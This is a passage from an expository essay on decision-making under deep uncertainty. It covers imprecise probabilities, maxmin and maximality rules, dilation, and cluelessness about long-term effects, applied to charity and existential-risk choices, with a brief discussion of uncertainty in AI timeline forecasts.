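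This is a good reason to build the model, but not to accept its spread of dates as a full account of the uncertainty. Corrections moved the median by more than two years, so the first version deserved much less than full trust. But titotal can be too strict. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal for the critique but thought it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. With only 11 data points, a close match wouldn't prove much, as titotal's own two curves show.

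The measurements are now uncertain too. A forecaster who wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar model would have to choose between a horizon of 11.3 hours and one of more than 270 hours. The two differ by over four and a half doublings, or about twenty months of progress at 4.5 months per doubling.

### Separate labels for confidence

Some organizations report probability separately from the strength of the evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, uses two scales. One assigns probability ranges to terms such as "likely" (at least 66 per cent) and "very unlikely" (at most 10 per cent). The other rates confidence from very low to very high, based on the quality and amount of the evidence and how far experts agree. The panel can therefore state a conclusion with low confidence without claiming to know its probability. The confidence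 scale comes close to measuring what Keynes called weight.

A single confidence scale combines things that can affect a decision differently. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser divide confidence into three dimensions: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information is likely to change the estimate. They found that each dimension had a distinct influence on how national security professionals judged proposed decisions.

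The engineer with the untested concrete could report that she has few records to rely on, that colleagues' estimates run from 1 to 19 per cent, and that a test would probably change her estimate a lot. The last point gives the owners a reason to order the test before deciding on repairs. If she had only called her estimate "low confidence", they could not have known whether waiting for a test would help.

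Readers also can't tell from a confidence label whether to raise or lower the estimate. Someone who reads "10 per cent, low confidence" will lower the figure if her own fallback is 1 per cent and raise it if her fallback is 50 per cent. Readers may also count the same doubt twice. The forecaster who reduced 90 per cent to 66 per cent has already allowed for the chance that her model is wrong. If she adds that her confidence is low, a reader who gives her figure 70 per cent trust and uses the same 10 per cent fallback will reduce it again, to 49 per cent. The forecaster can prevent this by publishing the model's 90 per cent, her 70 per cent trust in it and her 10 per cent fallback next to the final figure.

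## What if a belief is a range of probabilities?

The engineer with the untested concrete could settle on a 10 per cent chance of failure because she thought good and bad concrete equally likely. Another engineer is responsible for a dam made from a mixture that nobody has used before. She judges from similar dams that its chance of failing in the next decade is between 1 and 19 per cent. She has no reason to favour any figure in that range, but she doesn't think this justifies treating them all as equally likely. She can report the whole range instead of averaging it.

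Philosophers represent her belief with a credal set, which contains every probability function she regards as compatible with her evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member assigns an exact probability to every claim, and the engineer holds only the opinions that all the members share. They agree that the dam will probably survive, but not on whether it is safer than a dam with a known 10 per cent chance of failure.

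Unlike a distribution over probabilities, a credal set has no weights on its members. If it did, the engineer could take the mean and have a single credence again. If a failure would cost $100 million, her expected loss ranges from $1 million to $19 million, so she can't say whether repairs for $15 million are worthwhile. She needs a further rule to decide.

### Where ranges come from

The philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out that a person may give a range for two different reasons. She may have an exact credence that she cannot find by introspection, though careful questioning might reveal it. Or her evidence may not support one exact figure, so she has no exact credence to find. Levi was interested in the second case, and he thought that even a perfectly self-aware person could be in it.

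Exact probabilities can also produce a range. Suppose two safety arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and nobody knows whether they share assumptions. For any two events X and Y, the laws of probability require only that:

max(0, P(X) + P(Y) − 1) ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ min(P(X), P(Y))

The chance that both arguments are flawed therefore lies between 0 and 1 in 1,000. An analyst who multiplies the two figures and reports 1 in a million has assumed the flaws are independent. If she has no evidence for that, the range describes her knowledge better.

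Levi also used credal sets for groups that disagree. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two disasters a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both think the disasters are independent. They then put the chance of both disasters happening at 1/9 and 4/9, respectively. Averaging their forecasts gives each disaster a probability of 1/2 and both together 5/18. If the disasters were independent, the chance of both would be 1/4, so the average contradicts the forecasters' shared belief in independence. A set containing the two original forecasts preserves that belief.

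A published range is only a summary of a credal set. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of yellow. Every probability function in the set gives the two colours a combined probability of exactly 2/3, but a reader who saw only the two ranges would not know this.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

Someone with a credal set can avoid a Dutch book by having separate buying and selling prices, like the person with the rain tickets. Suppose her probabilities for a particular war by 2050 run from 0.1 to 0.3. She will pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the war breaks out, because that is the lowest value any function in her set gives the ticket. She will sell it for 30 cents or more, because 30 cents is the highest value.

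We can use any function in the set, such as one that gives the war a probability of 0.2, to show that no bookmaker can guarantee her a loss. Under that function, she never paid more for a ticket than its expected value and never sold one for less, so all her trades together have an expected value of zero or more. Trades that lost money whatever happened would have a negative expected value, so she cannot have made them. The proof covers any number of tickets on any number of events, provided all her prices come from the same set.

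Ranges that someone makes up one at a time can fail this condition. If she gives rain a range of 0.5 to 0.6 and no rain a range of 0.6 to 0.7, she will pay 50 cents for a ticket on rain and 60 cents for a ticket on no rain, though the two tickets together return only $1. No probability function fits both ranges. Ranges, like single probabilities, have to be coherent.

### Three rules for choosing

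Let C be the credal set, p any probability function in it, and Eₚ(f) the expected value of option f according to p. The most cautious of the well-known rules, the maxmin rule, ranks options by their lowest expected value:

Maxmin value of f = lowest Eₚ(f) for any p in C

The weighted rule, which economists call α-maxmin or the Hurwicz criterion, also takes the highest expected value into account:

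Weighted value of f = α × lowest Eₚ(f) + (1 − α) × highest Eₚ(f)

The number α runs from 0 to 1 and measures pessimism. At α = 1 the rule is the same as maxmin.

Maximality only eliminates options. It rules out f if some rival g satisfies:

Eₚ(g) > Eₚ(f) for every p in C

Every option that survives this test is permissible, and the rule does not rank the survivors.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) did for maxmin what Savage had done for expected utility. It listed conditions on a person's preferences and proved that she meets them exactly when she ranks options by their lowest expected utility across some set of probability functions. Two of the conditions replace the sure-thing principle. The first is that mixing two options with the same guaranteed outcome, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one she prefers. The second, uncertainty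 aversion, is that if she likes two options equally, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, suppose she is indifferent between betting on black and betting on white from an urn with unknown proportions of each. She must then like a gamble that picks one of those bets by a fair coin flip at least as much as either bet. The gamble is attractive because it gives her a known even chance of winning.

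Gilboa and Schmeidler, like Savage, start from preferences a person already has, so an undecided donor cannot use their theorem to choose a set of probabilities.

Hill explains that each rule departs from Savage's theory in a different way. Maxmin ranks any two options but violates the sure-thing principle, while maximality satisfies the principle but leaves many pairs of options unranked. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines the two approaches in one model with a single credal set. A choice is objectively rational in this model if every probability function in the set supports it, and subjectively rational if it has the higher minimum expected utility. A person could therefore follow the probability functions where they all agree and use maxmin where they don't.

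Levi proposed a stricter test than maximality, called E-admissibility, under which an option must be the best according to at least one function in the set. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and must choose between $10 if it lands heads, $10 if it lands tails, and $4 for certain. Whatever the bias, one of the bets is worth at least $5, so the $4 is never the best option and Levi's test excludes it. Maximality permits the $4 because neither bet is better than it under every function. Someone who applies maxmin chooses the $4, since each bet might be worth nothing.

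### A thousand lives or a small change in risk

An invented example shows how much the rules can differ. Option A is a health programme that saves 1,000 lives for certain. Option B is a research programme that changes the risk of human extinction in a world of 8 billion people. It could lower the risk by as much as one in a million (10⁻⁶) or, through side effects, raise it by as much as one in ten million (10⁻⁷). Everyone agrees on what the risk would be without the programme. Multiplying these changes by the population gives B a value between −800 and 8,000 expected lives.

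| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the midpoint | 1,000 | 3,600 | B |
| Maxmin | 1,000 | −800 | A |
| Weighted, α = 0.7 | 1,000 | 1,840 | B |
| Weighted, α = 0.9 | 1,000 | 80 | A |
| Maximality | 1,000 | −800 to 8,000 | Either |

Under the weighted rule, B is worth 8,000 − 8,800α. That exceeds 1,000 when α is below about 0.80, so even a fairly pessimistic donor would choose B. Maximality permits both options because B is better under the probability functions that give it a reduction of more than 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, while A is better under those that give B a smaller one.

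Under maxmin, the choice depends entirely on the possible side effects. If the donor found that B could lower the risk by as much as 10⁻³, its best case would rise to 8 million lives saved, but she would still choose A. If she became sure that B would lower the risk by at least 2 × 10⁻⁷, its worst case would be 1,600 lives saved, and she would choose B under all the rules. A donor who follows maxmin should therefore spend her research budget on studying how a project could backfire.

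The weighted rule is sensitive to the other end of the range. If B's best case were 80,000 lives, a donor with α = 0.9 would switch to B. Counting future generations could make the best case large enough to outweigh almost any degree of pessimism. A donor who states a range can therefore still be swayed by the very large numbers that Thorstad criticized.

She also has to decide which functions belong in the set. If she includes every function that the evidence doesn't rule out, she will be extremely cautious. Hill gives the example of an urn whose mixture of black and white balls is unknown. If the set contains every probability of black from 0 to 1, someone who follows maxmin would rather bet on black from an urn known to have one black ball in a hundred than on black from the unknown urn. She can avoid this by using a narrower set, say from 0.4 to 0.6, but then it is unclear whether she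 narrowed it because she believes something about how people fill urns or because she minds uncertainty less.

Hill reports a theorem that makes this ambiguity hard to remove. If two people follow maxmin and value outcomes in the same way, one is more averse to uncertainty than the other exactly when her set of probabilities contains the other's. The width of the set therefore reflects both what a person believes and how much she dislikes uncertainty. This causes trouble when scientists supply the facts and the public supplies the values, as in climate policy. A government told that the probability of some catastrophe is between 0.01 and 10 per cent needs to know whether the experts chose those endpoints because of the evidence or out of caution.

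### When the size of the danger is unknown

In the example of the two programmes, caution counted against reducing extinction risk because the effect of the research was uncertain, but it can count in favour when people are uncertain about the danger itself.

Suppose the risk of extinction from some hazard lies between 0 and 2 in 100,000, and a programme would remove 1 per cent of it. The programme would save between 0 and 1,600 lives in expectation, or 800 at the midpoint. A health charity could save 1,000 lives with the same money, so a donor who uses the midpoint chooses the charity. Suppose instead that she follows maxmin and compares total expected deaths. The worst case for either option is the highest risk, which implies 160,000 expected deaths. The charity would reduce this to 159,000 and the programme to 158,400, so she chooses the programme.

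However, she would reverse this decision if she applied maxmin only to the difference her own gift makes, because the programme might save nobody and the charity is sure to save 1,000. Someone who maximizes expected value would make the same choice either way, since subtracting the same baseline from both options leaves their order unchanged. Under maxmin, subtracting the baseline can change which probability function is the worst. A donor who wants the world to go well should look at the totals. She has a reason to look at the difference if she has the separate goal of being sure that she personally has done some good.

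A model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum compares work on existential risk with a nearer-term project in a similar way. Work on existential risk can make no difference because humanity would have survived anyway, or because the catastrophe happens despite it. The model gives the nearer-term project a value of 1 and humanity's survival a value of 100.

| What people know | Option | Value if risk reduction makes the difference | Value if it doesn't |
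|---|---|---|---|
| It would succeed, but may not be needed | Near-term project | 1 | 101 |
| It would succeed, but may not be needed | Risk reduction | 100 | 100 |
| It is needed, but may not succeed | Near-term project | 1 | 1 |
| It is needed, but may not succeed | Risk reduction | 100 | 0 |

If nobody knows anything about the probabilities, someone who follows maxmin chooses risk reduction when it is sure to succeed and the near-term project when risk reduction is sure to be needed. The forum model's author thought people could more plausibly be sure that risk reduction is needed than that it will succeed, and concluded that ambiguity aversion would probably push donors away from work on existential risk.

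A little algebra shows when this conclusion holds. Let *b* be the benefit of the near-term project, *V* the value of survival, *q* the chance that humanity survives without the extra work, and *s* the chance that it survives with it:

Value of the near-term project = *b* + *qV*

Value of risk reduction = *sV*

Under the weighted rule, greater pessimism lowers each value in proportion to the width of the range for *q* or *s*. Greater pessimism therefore favours risk reduction if people know less about *q* than about *s*, and the near-term project if they know less about *s*.

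A single donor can rarely move *s* far from *q*, so the two ranges usually have almost the same width. A programme that reliably removes a fixed share of an unknown danger makes the range for *s* slightly narrower, while one with doubtful effects can make it wider. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours projects whose effects people understand, even when they don't understand the danger, but it gives no general reason to support or avoid work on existential risk.

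### Soares's case against maxmin

Soares rejects maxmin as a general rule for ideal reasoners, though he accepts that it may be a useful rule of thumb for people, who tend to be overconfident. In one of his examples, a coin's chance of landing heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a ticket on either side costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 if it wins. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in heads expects to gain 5 cents on either ticket. Under maxmin, each ticket is judged by its worst-case expected value, a loss of 6 cents (0.4 × $1.10 − $0.50). Someone who follows maxmin therefore refuses both tickets when she can have only one, but she buys the pair, which costs $1 and is certain to return $1.10.

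A reader of Soares's essays added a fair coin. Suppose the fair coin decides which ticket is on offer, and she has to accept or refuse before it lands. Her chance of winning is now exactly one half, whatever the bias of the other coin:

½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*) = ½

She expects to gain 5 cents, so she accepts. But if she sees the fair coin first, she knows which ticket she would get and refuses it. She would therefore pay up to 5 cents not to see the coin.

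Economists had already raised this charge against theories of ambiguity aversion. Siniscalchi replied in *Two out of three ain't bad* that people who avoid free information still value it, but want to avoid a loss of commitment. Before the fair coin lands, the bettor would like to commit to taking whichever ticket comes up. If she could sign a contract to do so, seeing the coin would do her no harm. Without one, she knows she will change her mind, so she prefers not to see it.

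Siniscalchi argues that theorists who want to allow for every attitude to ambiguity must give up one of two other attractive ideas, either that a choice should depend only on what can still happen or that people should always want to carry out their earlier plans. He sees no rule of rationality that decides between them. His reply shows that the bettor's behaviour has a coherent explanation, but a bettor who cannot bind herself to a plan still loses the 5 cents, and many real decisions are made without a binding contract.

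In *Knightian uncertainty*, an essay against the maxmin rule, Soares argues that the rule doesn't even make people cautious. He describes two boxes, each with a drawer A and a drawer B. The player must open one drawer without knowing which box she has.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (expected value $3) | Win $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (expected value $5) | Win $10 |

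If she treats the identity of the box as Knightian and counts only dollars, drawer A has a minimum expected value of $3 and drawer B a minimum of $2, so she opens drawer A and almost certainly loses $1,000. Someone who thought the boxes equally likely would open drawer B, which would have an expected value of $6, compared with $4 for drawer A.

Soares proposes accounting for caution in the values assigned to outcomes. He would refuse to pay $1 million for a slightly better than even-money bet on a coin, because losing that much would hurt him more than winning it would help. He would still buy matching tickets on both sides, because together they guarantee a profit of $1. The values he assigns to these outcomes explain both choices without a special rule.

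A defender of maxmin can use the same remedy. If losing $1,000 is painful enough, drawer A has a low value in both boxes, and she will open drawer B. The example therefore shows that maxmin accounts only for unknown probabilities, so the utilities must reflect any dislike of known risks. But adjusting the utilities cannot produce Ellsberg's pattern of choices, since all of his bets had the same two payoffs. Soares accepts this because he regards the pattern as a mistake, but anyone who regards it as reasonable will find his remedy incomplete.

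Another of his examples is a bet on a tennis match that is already over. One player was much better, but the bettor doesn't know which. She might reason that the correct credence in a finished event is either 0 or 1. If she puts both numbers in her credal set and follows maxmin, she will refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one in her favour.

She confuses what may be true with what her evidence supports. A tossed coin under a cup has already landed heads or tails, but a credence of one half in heads is still reasonable. She should leave 0 and 1 out of her set. Soares can reply that she now needs a way to decide which uncertainties belong in the set and which to average as usual, and that maxmin doesn't provide one. This is the strongest part of his case. Knight thought situations differ by degree, but someone who uses maxmin has to treat some of her doubts as a range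 and the rest as ordinary probabilities, and her choices can depend on where she draws the line.

### Evidence that widens a range

Credal sets also behave strangely when people learn. The philosopher Roger White imagined a person who has no idea whether some claim is true. Someone who does know paints over a fair coin so that nobody can tell heads from tails. He then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up.

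Before the toss, her credence in heads was exactly one half. Now she can see the claim, and the coin has landed heads only if the claim is true. For any function in her set that gives the claim a probability *x*, Bayes' rule gives:

P(heads | claim facing up) = ½*x* ÷ (½*x* + ½(1 − *x*)) = *x*

Her new probability of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, because *x* can. If the denial had landed facing up, each function would give heads a probability of 1 − *x*, which covers the same range. Philosophers call this widening dilation. She knew in advance that it would happen whichever side landed up. White argued that a person who expects to have a particular credence whatever she learns should have it already.

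The best reply is to look at the individual members of the committee. A member who gives the claim a probability of 0.9 will put heads at 0.9 if he sees the claim and at 0.1 if he sees the denial. He thinks these results are equally likely, so on average he expects to stay at one half. A member who gives the claim a probability of 0.1 reacts in the opposite way. Each has updated correctly. The range is the same after either result, but these two members swap places within it depending on the result, so the two resulting credal sets are different.

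This defends the credal set as a description of belief, but dilation still causes a practical problem. Before the toss, someone who follows maxmin would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that returns $1 on heads. After seeing either side, she would pay nothing, so she has the same reason to look away as the bettor with the fair coin. Free information never makes a decision worse in expectation for someone with exact credences who maximizes expected utility, but that guarantee can fail when beliefs dilate.

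It also means that the width of a range is an unreliable measure of Keynes's weight of evidence. White's observer has learned something, yet her range for heads has widened. Conflicting evidence can have a similar effect. If one reliable witness tells her that a coin favours heads and another tells her that it favours tails, she has more evidence than before, but that evidence may justify a wide range.

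The opposite problem is that a range may never narrow. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and then sees evidence that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true. Her new range is 0.5 to about 0.99. If she had started with the full range from 0 to 1, it would have stayed the same however much evidence of this kind she saw, because Bayes' rule leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged.

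The statistician Peter Walley accepted that people who start from complete ignorance learn nothing, and recommended starting from something slightly less extreme. This advice is of limited help for extinction. A forecaster whose range starts at one in a billion can learn, but the same evidence raises the bottom of her range only to about nine in a billion. She needs a reason to exclude the smallest probabilities, which is hard to find without a model or reference class.

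### Does maximality permit too much?

Maximality avoids the pessimism of maxmin by permitting either option when the functions disagree about which is better, but its critics say it does this too often. In the example of the two programmes, it would still permit the research if the health programme were certain to save 7,900 lives, because the research might save 8,000. The donor would have to choose the health programme only if it saved more than 8,000 lives.

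Maximality also ignores how plausible a donor finds each probability function in the set. She may feel that nearly all her evidence points to a large benefit from the research and that harm is only a remote possibility. But as long as the set includes both a function on which the research is beneficial in expectation and one on which it is harmful, she can't use the rule to rank her options. She could weight the functions by plausibility, but a full set of weights would give her a mean, so she could maximize expected value in the ordinary way and wouldn't need the range.

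The philosopher Adam Elga tried to show that this permissiveness leads to plain mistakes. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias is about to hear two offers, one after the other.

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Each bet on its own has an expected value anywhere between −$10 and $15, so maximality permits her to refuse A and then B. But she gives up a guaranteed $5 by refusing both. Elga concluded that rational people must have exact credences.

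She can avoid the loss by comparing whole plans. Accepting both bets is worth $5 more than refusing both according to every function in her set, so maximality excludes the plan of refusing both. However, if she has already refused A when she considers B, she can no longer get the guaranteed $5 and has no decisive reason to accept B. The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think it is acceptable for a rule to permit refusal in such a case. Elga later acknowledged that some rules for credal sets forbid refusing both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that his argument, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong.

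In reply to the broader charge, defenders of maximality say that how much the rule permits depends on the evidence. In everyday matters the rule is strict. It forbids crossing a motorway blindfolded instead of using the footbridge, because the crossing is more dangerous under every reasonable probability function. The rule permits a great deal only when people know very little about the consequences, and a rule that picked a single option then would go beyond the evidence.

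This reply convincingly describes what the evidence supports, but the donor still has to decide how to spend her money. Defenders suggest that she choose among the permissible options for other reasons, such as a duty to people who are suffering now or a promise she has made. She would then support the health programme without claiming that it saves more lives in expectation. Someone who cares only about total consequences has no such reasons, so the rule leaves her choice between the health programme and the research open.

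## What if the important possibilities have not been thought of?

Every probability function in a credal set covers the same list of outcomes. A donor who uses maxmin or maximality may not know how likely an outcome is, but she knows what it is and how good or bad it would be. She knows neither of these things about an outcome that nobody has imagined. Philosophers call it unawareness when someone has not conceived of some of the relevant possibilities.

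Unawareness is a harder problem than missing probabilities because calculating an expected value requires a complete list of outcomes. If the donor lacks only a probability, she can still put limits on the expected value, since the probability must lie between 0 and 1 and she knows how good or bad the outcome would be. She can't do this for an outcome she hasn't thought of, because she doesn't know its value. She can add an entry called "something else" and give it a probability, as Soares does, but she still has to decide how good or bad it would be.

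Around 1930, manufacturers began to use chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators because the older gases were poisonous or flammable. An analyst comparing the gases could have estimated the chances of poisoning and fire. However good those estimates were, she could not have included damage to the ozone layer, because chemists discovered that danger only in the 1970s.

In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the British economists John Kay and Mervyn King contrast radical uncertainty with resolvable uncertainty, which people can remove by looking something up or represent with a known probability distribution. Radical uncertainty includes events nobody has imagined, as well as vague questions and missing information.

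*Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) recounts the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can forecast the course of history. New knowledge changes that course, and nobody can predict what that knowledge will be, because anyone who could state a future discovery would already have made it. Any list of future outcomes will therefore leave out some discoveries, but these omissions need not matter to every decision, and a family choosing a boiler can safely ignore most of them.

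### When the total could be positive or negative

Suppose an analyst compares a project with doing nothing. She gives 80 per cent of the weight to outcomes she has foreseen, in which the project does 100 units of good on average. She gives the other 20 per cent to outcomes she hasn't foreseen, in which the project's average effect could be anything from −600 to +600 units.

Lowest total = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−600) = −40

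Highest total = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 600 = 200

She can't say whether the project does good or harm in expectation. To be sure it does good, she would need a reason to think that the unforeseen outcomes average better than −400, or that the foreseen outcomes have more than about 86 per cent of the weight.

The example simplifies her problem by giving her the limits of −600 and +600. A real analyst would have to estimate them from the size of the errors in earlier analyses. If a project might affect the survival of humanity, an outcome she hasn't thought of could matter far more than all the outcomes she listed.

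### Simple and complex cluelessness

We can be clueless about the total consequences of even ordinary acts. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves imagines someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and that can change which child a couple conceives. That child will do things another child would not have done, and the effects will continue for generations. These effects will almost certainly matter more than the old lady's safe crossing.

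These effects are also unlikely to cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good. The total will be about 80 units from zero on average, and the chance that it is exactly zero is less than 1 per cent. With four times as many effects, the average distance from zero doubles.

Greaves argues that the helper can still compare *expected* values. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. The helper should give the two stories equal probability, so they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

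The philosopher James Lenman rejects the principle of indifference, on which this reply relies. Under this principle, people give possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how people divide up the possibilities, as with Alexander's 50 per cent default for AI. Greaves answers that the helper needs only a restricted version of the principle, for possibilities that mirror each other exactly. She adds that people who rejected all such reasoning would also have to reject much of medical statistics, which often starts by treating the hypotheses alike.

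Complex cluelessness arises when the possibilities are not symmetrical. Greaves defines it as having some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of the alternative, other reasons to think the reverse, and no clear way to weigh them against each other.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Saving children may increase the population, or reduce it if parents have fewer children once they expect more of them to survive. A larger population could damage the environment but could also produce more inventions. Foreign-funded health care might weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. None of these arguments has an exact counterpart on the other side, so the principle of indifference gives a donor no reason to treat them as equally strong.

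Complex cluelessness is not the same as unawareness, because a donor can be in this position even if she has thought of every relevant possibility. Unawareness makes her position worse by adding considerations that she can't even begin to weigh.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails, and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes. Purely simple cases are hard to find. Helping someone across the road might encourage onlookers to be kind, or make a waiting driver impatient and careless, and these possibilities are not symmetrical. Greaves herself points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also meets her conditions for complex cluelessness, yet most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. She concludes that donors may be wrong to feel so troubled, or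 that her conditions don't explain why they do.

### Bednets or wishes

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, uses credal sets to apply this problem to the choice between charities. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which pays for special experiences for critically ill children. One wish costs about $7,500 on average. According to the GiveWell estimates he cites, the same sum spent on the Against Malaria Foundation's bednets would do as much good as preventing between two and ten deaths of young children. Mogensen argues that a donor who cares only about doing the most good may still have no reason to prefer the bednets.

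His argument has three premises:

- Under any reasonable probability function, nearly all the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-term effects.
- The evidence about those effects is so poor that the donor should have a credal set, and the set should be wide enough to include some functions that favour each charity.
- She should follow maximality, which ranks one option above another only if every function in the set does.

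If the first premise is true, the number of possible future lives makes the second plausible. Suppose humanity could have 10¹⁶ future lives, the figure Bostrom used. Saving ten children then has the same expected value as lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 10¹⁵. To prefer the bednets, the donor would have to be confident that the bednets don't raise the probability of extinction by more than this compared with the wishes, but nobody can measure the effect of a donation so precisely.

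Mogensen thinks the donor would remain undecided even if the bednets saved one more child, so he doesn't claim that the two charities are equally good.

Mogensen admits that he cannot prove how wide a donor's credal set should be, and he appeals to intuition instead. The philosopher James Joyce has shown that ignorance doesn't always justify a range of probabilities. In his example, someone draws a coin from an urn that contains, for every coin biased towards heads, another equally biased towards tails. The coin could have any bias, but her credence in heads should be exactly one half. Mogensen's case for maximality is also modest, since he says only that nobody can rule it out. His argument therefore shows that donors lack a secure reason to rank bednets above wishes, but not that the usual ranking is wrong.

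Donors can't escape this problem by supporting work to prevent extinction instead. Mogensen thinks there is no good evidence that such work achieves its aims. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that even he understates the uncertainty, because he does not account for important considerations that nobody has discovered yet.

### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

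Anthony DiGiovanni's 2025 series of essays centres on what these undiscovered considerations mean for impartial altruists, who give weight to the consequences of their acts for everyone, however distant. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) proposes "unawareness-inclusive expected value", which is usually a range instead of a single number. To find the range, an altruist would calculate the expected value under every plausible way of evaluating the outcomes she understands only vaguely. She can call one act better than another only if it has a higher expected value under all of them.

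DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument with three premises. The normative premise is that an altruist can justify preferring act A to act B because of its consequences only if she has reason to expect that an idealized version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. A rule of thumb that favours A isn't enough unless she has reason to think it tracks those consequences.

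The conceptual premise is that she has no such reason if her understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Her understanding can be too coarse even for outcomes she has thought of. For instance, "Humanity keeps control of AI" describes an enormous number of possible futures, some much better than others. The empirical premise is that people's understanding of total consequences is this coarse for any pair of acts. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism gives people no justification for preferring any act to any other.

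People are unaware of many consequences when they choose a medicine, so the argument seems to undermine ordinary decisions too. DiGiovanni replies that people can trust their judgment when they understand how an act produces its results and have often succeeded in similar situations. A doctor prescribing a familiar drug meets both conditions if her aim is to relieve a headache, but someone trying to improve the whole future meets neither. Effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of whether a project was good, and DiGiovanni expects them to discover more.

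This answers the charge that his argument would forbid all practical reasoning, but his claim about "any pair of acts" remains very strong. People have sometimes been wrong about the direction of an effect, but that does not show that they are never entitled to an opinion about it. DiGiovanni says only that people are "probably" clueless about every current comparison, and that more evidence and better concepts might change this.

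*A case for ignoring unawareness*, an essay written for a competition, considers the response that altruists may as well assume the argument is wrong, because if it is right they have no good reason to choose one act over another. DiGiovanni answers that people have other reasons for acting, such as compassion and a duty not to deceive, which can guide them when total consequences cannot. Assuming the argument is wrong is still reasonable when those other reasons don't favour any option. A donor in that position who thinks there is even a 10 per cent chance that DiGiovanni is wrong loses nothing by following her best estimate. If following it required her to deceive someone, she would need more confidence in the estimate.

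### Putting a number on the remainder

The most direct reply is to treat unawareness like any other uncertainty and give the unforeseen outcomes a probability and an average value. If the analyst in the numerical example sets that average at 0, the project's expected value is 80. DiGiovanni objects that this choice is arbitrary. The analyst could just as easily have chosen −450, which would make the expected value −10.

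But she doesn't need an exact figure. If past projects of the same kind gave her good reason to think the average is no lower than −300, the total would be at least 20, and she could support the project. Evaluators can collect such evidence for health programmes by going back years later to look for side effects, but they can't do this for a project whose main effects lie thousands of years ahead. The objection is therefore much stronger against estimates about the distant future than against estimates of what bednets will do next year.

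Another reply, which DiGiovanni quotes from MacAskill, is that the chance of doing unexpected harm cancels in expectation against the chance of doing more good than expected. This would also set the remainder at 0. DiGiovanni answers that people who don't know the direction of the unforeseen effects needn't think that the good and bad ones balance exactly, and that discovering a new consequence would upset the balance.

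The second part of his answer is weak. A person's credence in heads changes when she sees how a fair coin has landed, but this doesn't show that one half was the wrong credence before the toss. His doubt about exact balance is more convincing, because people notice the consequences that interest them, not a random sample. A project's supporters, for example, may look harder for benefits than for harms. If so, the unforeseen effects will tend to be worse than the foreseen ones.

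One of DiGiovanni's readers welcomed this point, since anyone who knows the direction of a bias can correct for it. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests biases in several directions and he sees no clear way to combine them. The reader is right about biases with a known direction, such as the optimizer's curse, which makes the projects that look best seem better than they are, and donors should correct for them. Even then, they may have no reason to think the remaining effects average exactly zero.

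### Fragile credences

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, keeps single probabilities and describes cluelessness as fragility. A credence is fragile if further evidence would probably change it a lot. On this view, a clueless donor has a best estimate of whether bednets do good overall, but it is fragile. Like the engineer with the untested concrete, she may gain more from research than from acting at once.

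Suppose a donor is considering a gift with a direct benefit of 10 units and an indirect effect that is equally likely to be +100 or −100. Finding out which before she gives would be worth up to 45 units, because she could keep her money if the indirect effect were negative. But if her research had only a 1 in 100 chance of finding the answer, it would be worth up to 0.45 units.

Lewis applies this to the Against Malaria Foundation. It is probably harder to learn how population size affects technological progress than to learn how many children bednets save. But Lewis thinks the effect on technology is the better subject for further research, because it could matter so much more to the total. He considers such questions extremely hard but not hopeless.

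This advice is useful for effects that someone has identified, but less useful for unawareness, because nobody can commission a study of a consequence that nobody has imagined. DiGiovanni suggests that researchers could study the problem indirectly by testing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered important new considerations at different rates, to see which methods remain reliable when such discoveries are common.

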